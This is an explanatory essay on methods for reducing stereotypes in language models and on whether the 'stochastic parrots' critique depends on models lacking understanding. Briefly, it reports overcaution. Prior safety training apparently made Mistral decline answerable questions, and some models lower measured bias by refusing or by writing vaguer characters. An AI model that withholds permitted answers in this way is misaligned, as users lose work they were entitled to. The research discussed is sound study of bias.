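During post-training, developers can show a model pairs of answers and teach it to prefer the less biased one. A common method is direct preference optimisation. Let P be the probability that the model now gives an answer and P₀ the probability it gave before this training. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, training tries to increase:

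- m = ln[P(c)/P₀(c)] − ln[P(r)/P₀(r)]

If c rises from 40% to 60% and r falls from 40% to 20%, m is ln 1.5 − ln 0.5, or about 1.1.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (*Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, 2026) applied this to three models, using 3,847 questions about gender from BBQ, and then also tested the models on other kinds of bias. Some of the test questions can't be answered from the text, and the table shows the percentage of these for which the models correctly said so, before and after training.

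| Model | Gender | Physical appearance | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.6, then 99.4 | 88.8, then 77.8 | 92.4, then 92.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6, then 89.4 | 57.6, then 43.3 | 73.4, then 67.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.4, then 100 | 88.1, then 85.7 | 96.3, then 94.2 |

All three models improved or stayed near perfect on gender but got worse on physical appearance. An overall score would have hidden the decline, because accuracy rose on questions that the text does answer, from 68.0% to 88.2% for Llama on appearance. Llama may simply have become more likely to name someone, since half of its training questions had a definite answer. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether it named the stereotyped person.

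The results also show that too much caution can make a model less accurate. Before this training, Mistral correctly answered only 47.8% of the questions about sexual orientation when the text contained the answer. Paraschou and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training had made such models reluctant to answer. They trained and tested the models on the same kind of multiple-choice question, so the study doesn't show how the training affected the stories the models write.

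### Acmite, step by step

In October 2026, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, described a method that trains a model against general stereotypes instead of individual biased sentences. They took biased sentences and gender stereotypes from two existing datasets and had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, restate each stereotype in a standard form. DeepSeek also wrote a fair counterpart for each one. For "Women are naturally suited to nursing", the counterpart is that suitability depends on individual skills and training. This produced 3,953 stereotypes. Training then works as follows:

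1. The model answers a practice task, and DeepSeek rewrites the answer if it contains gender assumptions that the task didn't call for.
2. Software finds up to three stereotypes related to the task, avoiding near-duplicates.
3. The model predicts each word of the cleaned answer in three ways. P is its prediction from the task alone, S is its prediction with a stereotype added to the prompt, and F is its prediction with the fair counterpart added.
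4. Training adjusts a small add-on, called an adapter, to reduce the total below. The original model stays unchanged.

- loss = −ln P(cleaned answer) + a × D(S, P) + b × D(S, F)

The first term is averaged over the words of the answer and keeps the model able to do the task. D measures how far apart two predictions are by adding up p ln(p/q) over all possible next words, and is zero when they match. If adding a stereotype raises the probability of "she" from 60% to 90%, and "he" is the only alternative, D(S, P) is about 0.23. The weight a rises from 1 to 2 or 3 during training, and b stays at 1.

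Reducing D(S, P) trains the model to ignore the stereotype in the prompt. That isn't enough if the model already writes "she" for a nurse 90% of the time, so reducing D(S, F) also moves its prediction towards the one it makes with the fair counterpart. Both terms directly train only S, the prediction with a stereotype in the prompt. A parent asking for a story about a nurse usually doesn't include a stereotype, so any improvement in that story has to come from the cleaned answers or carry over through the adapter.

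When a user sends a request, the system compares it with the stored stereotypes and switches on the adapter only if the request is similar enough to one of them. The table shows scores before and after. For the two bias tests, the score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model favors the stereotyped version, so 50 is ideal. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | GSM8K |
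|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 59.1, then 55.6 | 67.5, then 64.4 | 80.9, then 81.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.5, then 56.3 | 67.5, then 67.0 | 79.6, then 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4, then 59.4 | 70.7, then 68.1 | 84.2, then 80.9 |

The gains are consistent but small. Most of the published CrowS-Pairs percentages fit a set of 320 pairs, which would mean that Qwen improved on only four. Llama's three-point drop in mathematics is puzzling. In tests with Phi, the software switched on the adapter for fewer than 1% of the science and mathematics questions, and it compares requests in the same way for every model. At that rate, the adapter could hardly have caused Llama's drop, which may instead reflect variation between runs.

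With the adapter always on, Phi's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.2 to 69.2, but switching it on selectively kept the score at 76.9. A request for a story about a nurse may switch it on, and Lan and colleagues did not measure how the adapter affects the quality of stories.

Some rival methods did much more damage. Training on GenderAlign, a set of preferences, lowered Llama's accuracy on BBQ from 75.0% to 35.2% when the right answer was "unknown", and from 81.2% to 39.3% when the text contained the answer. Random guessing among the three options would score 33%.

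The researchers provide only four examples of free text from Acmite, which they selected. In one, a chief executive and an assistant enter a boardroom. The original Phi model makes the executive a man and the assistant "a poised woman", while Acmite doesn't mention the sex of either. In another, a couple have promotions in different cities. The original model has the husband move and the wife stay, while Acmite has "one" move and "the other" stay. Acmite's continuations avoid the stereotype by being vaguer. Four selected examples can't show how often that happens, or whether a longer story would still be worth reading.

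### Rewarding equal treatment

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on open-ended answers. It studies reinforcement learning with a reward model, a program that scores answers. In its method, the language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

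This method never compares answers written for a daughter with those written for a son. If the reward model gives higher scores to gentle stories for daughters and bold ones for sons, training will teach the model to make the same distinction. Demir and colleagues found that their reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Ordinary training improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups.

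The remedy uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, each labeled for whether the difference matters to the task. If it shouldn't matter in a pair about a son and a daughter, software rewrites the son's answers to refer to a daughter, for example by changing "he" to "she". The reward model then scores both sets of answers under the daughter's prompt, so any tendency to score one prompt higher than the other cancels out. If the daughter's original answers average 7 and the rewritten ones average 8, the penalty is half the squared difference, or 0.5. Training repeats the comparison under the son's prompt and is designed to reduce both penalties.

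Demir and colleagues report smaller differences between groups, no loss of overall quality, and answers that still adapted when race or gender was relevant. But equal quality doesn't guarantee similar content, because a gentle story and a bold one could get the same score. Like other methods that use matched prompts, this one also misses stereotypes that appear in every user's answers.

### Telling the model to avoid stereotypes

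Adding an instruction to a prompt takes almost no effort, and any chatbot user can do it. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested an instruction on models that Anthropic had trained with human feedback. They added "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" to BBQ questions. In another version, the model also wrote out how to avoid bias before answering. For the largest model, the instruction and the reasoning together cut the bias score by 84%.

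The same approach overcorrected in a test about admitting students to a law class. Without the instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. With the instruction and reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student. None of the experiments measured bias in stories or letters.

Ganguli and colleagues found that the ability appeared in models with at least 22 billion parameters, but *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models make poor use of outside feedback when they revise. Liu, Mao and colleagues found in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) that performance levels off after several rounds of self-review.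 In Borah and Mihalcea's task assignments, reflection made GPT-4 reverse the stereotype instead of assigning tasks without regard to sex.

In free text, instructions can reduce one bias and increase another. Wan and Chang told three models to show no gender or racial bias in how agentic their language was. The table shows the effect on reference letters. The score is the variance between groups in how much more agentic than communal the language is, so 0 means no difference between groups.

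| Model | Gender, without and with the instruction | Race, without and with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.56, then 3.15 | 8.02, then 51.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.06, then 69.88 | 7.90, then 47.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.93, then 23.65 | 26.29, then 20.30 |

Variance squares the differences, so these numbers make the changes look larger than they are. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gender gap fell from about 9 percentage points to about 2.5, while the standard deviation between racial groups rose from about 3 points to 7. Averaged over letters, biographies and professor reviews, the instruction reduced bias in Llama, increased it in Mistral and left it about the same in GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also reversed some gaps. GPT-3.5 Turbo's reviews of white professors went from leaning about 6 points towards men to leaning about 17 points towards women. These models are old, but the result is a good reason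 not to assume that a sensible-sounding instruction works.

For some biases, ordinary software is more reliable than an instruction to the model. A storytelling service that wants half its nurses to be men could choose each nurse's gender at random and put it in the prompt. That would correct the share of men, but it wouldn't stop the model from making the women gentler than the men.

### When the groups really do differ

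Some questions require a model to treat groups differently. A synagogue may prefer Jewish candidates for certain roles, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not a baseball cap. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 16,000 new multiple-choice questions, half of which call for such a distinction. GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions.

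They then added four published debiasing instructions to the prompts of three of the larger models. In nearly every case, the models got worse at recognising real differences. Some gave wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would, after the instruction was added, answer that neither sex was.

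Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't. The study didn't test free text, but a similar mistake is easy to imagine in a story set in a convent or a nineteenth-century army. For creative writing, Wang and colleagues suggest letting the user decide, as Google Translate does when it offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender.

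### Changing probabilities and activations

Developers can also reduce bias as the model chooses each word. Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, trained one small model on biased text and another on anti-biased text, and used the difference between them to adjust a large model's probabilities. If the anti-biased model gives "he" a higher probability after "nurse" than the biased one does, the method raises the large model's probability for "he". This takes less computation than retraining the large model, and a developer can inspect every change in probability. Tong and colleagues report lower bias on several measures with little effect on general performance.

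Xu and colleagues had found a serious drawback in an earlier method of this kind, which used a small model to steer GPT-2 away from toxic words. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Without the method, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-Aligned English. At the method's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

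Another method steered GPT-2 by changing its activations during generation. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 for harmless White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 for harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Raters also found the steered models' continuations worse in African American English.

More recent work changes activations to target a particular bias. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, compared a model's activations for pairs such as "He is" and "She is" to find a direction v that represents gender. They then removed that direction from the activations h:

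- new h = h − (h · v)v

They did this at one layer or at the last five layers, and also tried instructions and a method that edits the model's parameters, for a total of 160 trials across ten models and four kinds of bias. Each trial's StereoSet score combined how evenly the model chose between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences with how well it avoided irrelevant ones.

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of trials. For other biases, it got significantly worse in 31.5% of comparisons. A change with no real effect would lower the preference for stereotypes about half the time. Editing parameters lowered it in 72.5% of trials, but that method had been trained on sentences from the same test. Instructions lowered it in 45% of trials, and changing activations lowered it in 35% or 42.5%.

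Some of the variation may be chance, since the test had only 78 items on religion. It also measured which sentences a model preferred, not the stories it wrote. The evidence from stories is no more encouraging. When Muthukumarana and colleagues swapped activations, the wording didn't reliably change, though they were looking for a cause rather than testing a remedy.

Software can also correct a text after the model has written it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) warns that this can introduce errors from outside sources and make answers much slower.

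### Checks before and after a change

Someone who uses a model to write stories or plans can't rely on a remedy's published score, because it probably comes from a different model and task. A trial on the actual task could go as follows:

1. Set the standard before looking at any results. Decide, for example, what share of nurses should be women, and whether a user's country or first name may affect a story. Also decide how much loss of quality would be acceptable.

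2. Collect requests like those that real users send, in several wordings and in every language the service supports. Include matched prompts, prompts that name no group, prompts in dialect, and some for which treating groups alike would be wrong. For plans, give each name every set of skills in turn, so that Lily is sometimes the only person who can repair a computer.

3. Generate enough text. Detecting a fall in the share of female nurses from 80% to 60% takes about 80 stories before the change and 80 after it, for an 80% chance of success. A fall from 55% to 50% takes nearly 1,600 each.

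4. Run the unchanged system at least twice to see how much the results vary. Muthukumarana and colleagues repeated their bedtime-story test five times, with up to 420 stories for each sex every time. For GPT-4.1, agency words were sometimes slightly more common for sons and sometimes slightly more common for daughters. A developer who had changed the prompt between two of those runs could have mistaken chance for an effect.

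5. Count who appears and who gets which task, and have people read a sample for how the characters come across. Some readers should know the groups and places described. Record refusals, changes of subject, vague characters and factual errors too, because a model can lower its bias score by writing less about people.

6. Change one thing and repeat every check, including those for biases the change wasn't meant to affect. With 20 measures, about one will look significantly different by chance at the usual 5% level, so confirm any surprising result on new requests.

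7. Keep the old version until the results are in, and repeat the checks whenever the developer updates the model. If a new instruction narrows the gender gap in reference letters but more than doubles the differences between racial groups, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the old prompt may be the better choice.

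## Does the critique depend on models not understanding language?

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" claims that models absorb bias from their training data, and that a model joins word forms by probability without reference to meaning. Readers often treat these as a single claim. If the claim about bias depended on the claim about meaning, evidence that models understand language would count against both. A forum post, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, lists at least seven distinct claims that people have made using the phrase "stochastic parrots", and treats them separately because they have very different implications.

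### From form to meaning

Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, made the case about meaning in a 2020 paper, "Climbing towards NLU" (natural language understanding). They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use e to get across. Understanding e means working out i. If a nurse says "roll up your sleeve", the patient understands by recognising what the nurse wants done with a real sleeve. The argument then has three steps:

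- A language model trains only on form, meaning the written words themselves.
- Communicative intents concern things outside language, such as sleeves.
- Form alone doesn't show what those things are, so a model trained only on form can't learn meaning.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts B off and answers A itself. It handles small talk well, but then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, or asks what to do about a bear. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't give useful help because it has no experience of coconuts or bears. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language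 Models?* (2025) compares the story to John Searle's "Chinese Room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook.

Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand A's messages even while its replies fool A. They also conclude, as Guerzhoy (2024) summarises the argument in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, that complicated questions would necessarily expose it. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, which is evidence against this second conclusion but isn't decisive, because the web contains plenty of advice about bears and the octopus had only two people's messages. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) finds that the story has severe drawbacks as a test, similar to those of Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. The claim that the octopus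 lacks understanding doesn't depend on any test, however, because it follows from Bender and Koller's definition of understanding.

The 2021 paper repeats and extends this argument. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors write that a language model produces text without communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of what the reader is thinking. They also cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of understanding and showed that BERT and similar models had been relying on them. Bender later applied the argument to ChatGPT. In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) writes that a large language model learns only which letters and punctuation are likely to come next.

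### What counts as meaning

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts Bender and Koller's proof under some common definitions of meaning but not others. It gives the example of a translation system that interprets every sentence using a rich internal model of the world. If the system built that model from text alone, the proof still implies that it works without meaning. On this definition, having no access to meaning implies nothing about how well a system translates, though someone who hears the claim may expect it to translate badly.

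*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar result using the work of the philosophers Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. Frege distinguished a phrase's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. The octopus doesn't have meaning if meaning requires access to the planet, but if sense also counts as meaning, one can argue that a model's internal representations carry some. The objection is to the step that ties meaning to things outside language.

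Another objection accepts that step but holds that form can supply the connection. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the octopus story is strongest if a representation can get its content only from causal or informational contact with the world. The alternative is that it gets its content from structural correspondence. A metro map represents a network because its stations connect in the same way as the real ones, and a model's representations might be about coconuts, palms and beaches for the same reason.

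There is some evidence for such a correspondence. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that word embeddings from language models can be mapped onto embeddings from vision models precisely enough to find the right visual concept from the text alone. Text therefore carries a lot of information about how things look. A defender of Bender and Koller could still reply that the relations among words might fit more than one set of things, as a metro map without names might fit more than one city, and that something other than text has to determine which things the words refer to.

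### Looking inside the model

Researchers can test more directly whether a model has any internal representation of the world. In the best-known experiment, they trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever showing it a board or the rules. The model's activations encoded the position of the discs. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in that position.

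That second step shows that the model used the representation. By contrast, Muthukumarana and colleagues found that the child's gender was plainly present in the activations, but swapping them between stories for sons and daughters had no reliable effect.

Another small model was trained on programs in Karel, a simple language for controlling a robot on a grid. It developed a representation of what the programs did, and altering that representation changed its output accordingly. The correct programs it wrote were shorter on average than those in its training data, so it wasn't just copying them. In a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found "internally generated plans for its future outputs". Such planning is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper's description of a system that stitches word forms together "haphazardly".

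The Othello results show that learning to predict form can produce a model of what the form describes. Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, so the results don't show how accurately a chatbot represents hospitals or families. If meaning is defined as requiring contact with the outside world, they also don't show that the model has learned meaning, because even a perfect representation of the board wouldn't provide that contact.

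The artist Salvaggio (2026) defends the 2021 wording in a line-by-line reading of the passage. He is willing to say that a language model's text is grounded in a model of "its own" closed world, a picture that arises from the training text and differs from the real world. This distinction matters for bias, since a language model could have a detailed and consistent picture of hospital life in which every nurse is a woman because most of its training text describes hospitals that way.

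### Feedback, pictures and proofs

Developers no longer train models only to continue text, which weakens the first step of the argument. The journalist Kelsey Piper has objected that calling a model a stochastic parrot, or a mere next-word predictor, describes pretraining and ignores post-training. People who rate answers during post-training read them for meaning, and their ratings change the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* covers models that process images, and agents that act, observe the result and adapt. An octopus that had seen photographs of coconuts, and had heard whether its last catapult worked, would be in a much better position to understand language than the original octopus.

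Salvaggio finds human feedback the hardest case for the critique. He hesitates over the claim that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the reader, because an entire industry adjusts that text to suit an imagined reader. He finds access to outside information a weaker challenge. If a chatbot checks whether a train has left, he argues, the answer arrives as more text, and the chatbot responds to it as it would to any prompt. A person who checks the timetable on a phone also gets only text, but probably has experience of trains.

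Recent AI-written proofs count against the critique's use of the word "haphazardly" to describe language models. In a November 2024 lecture, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, it is correct "just by chance", and compared asking a model to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers (*Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, The Student Life). Two years later, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic released an AI-written proof on 23 November and OpenAI followed with its own, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. In "VP ≠ VNP" (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the theorem the year's most important result in his field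 so far.

Chance can't explain such a proof. Even if a proof had only 100 steps, a model choosing at random between a right and a wrong option at each step would get them all right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Bender may have meant something weaker, that a system trained to predict likely text isn't designed to produce true statements, so any truth in its output is a by-product. That describes pretraining fairly well, but not later training that rewards a model for answers that software has marked correct.

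The proofs don't affect the definition of meaning, though. Mathematics can rely on form more than almost any other field, and Lean checks proofs without anyone supposing that it understands them. Someone can consistently believe that a model proved VP ≠ VNP and that it doesn't know what ordinary words like "coconut" mean.

### The critics' replies

Mitchell and Bender, who co-wrote the paper, were still writing about the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026. Mitchell published "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot" in March, and Bender published "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions" in May. IEEE Spectrum interviewed Bender in June (Bender, in *Media*).

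In an encyclopedia article published the same month in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) suggests that a model only reproduces the distribution of word forms, and that the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. She holds that good test scores don't show that a system has an ability unless someone has a theory of how it produces the right answers.

Her article also mentions ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that followed simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" ELIZA is a good reason to distrust fluent conversation as evidence of understanding. But readers' tendency to find sense in text doesn't explain the Othello experiment or proofs that software has checked, since neither depends on a reader's interpretation. Research on models' activations is also beginning to provide the kind of theory Bender asks for.

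Some people reply that humans are parrots too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted in 2022 that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender answered in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people do reuse one another's phrases, but they do it because the phrases are meaningful to them and they want to communicate something. That is a fair description of people, but it isn't evidence about what happens inside a model.

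In 2021, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas cited the writings of Helen Keller, who was deafblind, and Daniel Kish, who is blind, to argue that people need no particular sense to develop concepts. In slides for a talk, Bender (2026) replies that he can't show that models have inner lives and relationships as people do, and that the analogy dehumanises disabled people by likening them to something that plainly isn't human. The argument also has a gap, because Keller learned through touch and from other people. Her life shows that a person can form concepts without sight or hearing, but not that a system could do so with no senses at all.

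Other critics have changed how they use the metaphor. Salvaggio defines a stochastic parrot as a system that writes fluently without informed intention or accountability. He admits that this definition may differ from the original. In Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, he describes agentic systems as "stochastic flocks" instead of parrots.

Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, fault two common responses to language models. Some people invoke the parrot to dismiss the models, and others treat each improvement as a reason to update the critique. In their view, both groups misdiagnose the problem, which is in what sense the models work and who loses out. They keep the metaphor, provided people use it precisely, because it identifies what people give up when they hand over intellectual work. They are right that such losses don't disappear because a model improves. But how well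 a model works does matter for bias, since a model that can spot a stereotype might help remove it.

### Prejudice in people who understand

The claim about bias requires only that a model learns which words go together. A program that just counted how often "she" appears near "nurse" would learn the association without understanding anything. People who understand the words learn such associations too. In Baumler and Daumé's study, people working without AI made nearly all their fictional presidents men.

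Bender, Gebru and their co-authors write that what people say reflects their worldviews, including their biases, and this is how bias gets into the training text. The people who wrote that text understand language, so understanding it doesn't eliminate prejudice. The experimental evidence also holds whether or not models understand language. Measured bias fell when Biderman and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns in the training text.

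A more capable model may acquire biases that a simpler one couldn't. To be biased against someone for writing in African American English, a model has to associate a way of writing with a kind of person, which a crude word counter wouldn't do. Masoudian and colleagues found that the larger DeepSeek models followed gender stereotypes more closely than the smallest, so greater size and ability don't reliably reduce stereotyping.

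Most of the harm to readers also doesn't depend on whether models understand language. A child who hears a hundred stories about gentle female nurses hears the same words whether or not the model understood them. The 2021 paper does connect its two claims through the reader, who looks for an intention behind the text and may take a stereotype in it as somebody's view. The environmental argument doesn't depend on understanding either, and Gebru was still making it in November 2026, when Duran (2026) interviewed her about the toll of data centres in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*.

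### Recognising a stereotype

Whether a model understands language does affect which remedies can work. A model that could only recombine familiar wording might learn to avoid stereotypes that people had labelled, but it would miss unfamiliar ones. Developers would then have to do nearly all the work of reducing bias themselves, by choosing the training text and the examples. A model that could apply the idea of a stereotype to new cases could check its own drafts or another model's training data.

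Developers and researchers already rely on models' ability to recognize bias in text. OpenAI uses GPT-4o to judge whether differences between answers are harmful stereotypes, and Acmite has DeepSeek rewrite answers that contain unwarranted assumptions about gender. The ability is uneven, though, since GPT-4o agreed with human raters less about race than about gender.

Recognising a stereotype doesn't guarantee avoiding it. GPT-4 could usually tell whether a plan was biased, but it wrote the most stereotyped plans in Borah and Mihalcea's study and overcorrected when it reviewed its own work. Similarly, a manager may know that "women are better organisers" is a stereotype and still ask a woman to handle the sign-in sheet.

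Researchers could test whether a model recognises stereotypes by inventing one that isn't in its training data. They might describe an island whose people, according to their neighbours, are careless with boats, and then ask for stories about the islanders. Some prompts would mention the neighbours' opinion, and others would give evidence about individual sailors. A model that portrayed every islander as careless would have absorbed the belief, while one that questioned it without a reminder would have recognised a stereotype it couldn't have memorised. The results would be useful to developers even if nobody agreed on a definition of meaning.

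### Who answers for the text

The 2021 paper objects to machine-written text partly because it can enter a conversation with nobody accountable for it. If a model has no intentions, it can't be responsible for what it writes, so people must be. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend wording that assigns agency to the people who use a system rather than to the system. "The chatbot gave Lily the sign-in sheet" leaves out the teacher who followed the plan and the company that sold the product. "The teacher used a chatbot's plan to assign the work" includes the teacher but still leaves out the company.

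Evidence that a model understands language wouldn't by itself move that responsibility to the model. An employer can be responsible for a discriminatory letter even if the employee who wrote it understood every word. A model can't pay compensation or lose a professional licence. The 2021 paper suggests asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A company could accept that accountability now, in a contract, without changing the model.

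However, a model's abilities may affect how much blame people deserve. A company in 2021 could plausibly say that no practical tool would have caught a subtle slight in one reference letter among thousands. If the company's own model can now identify that slight when asked, the company has less excuse for never checking.
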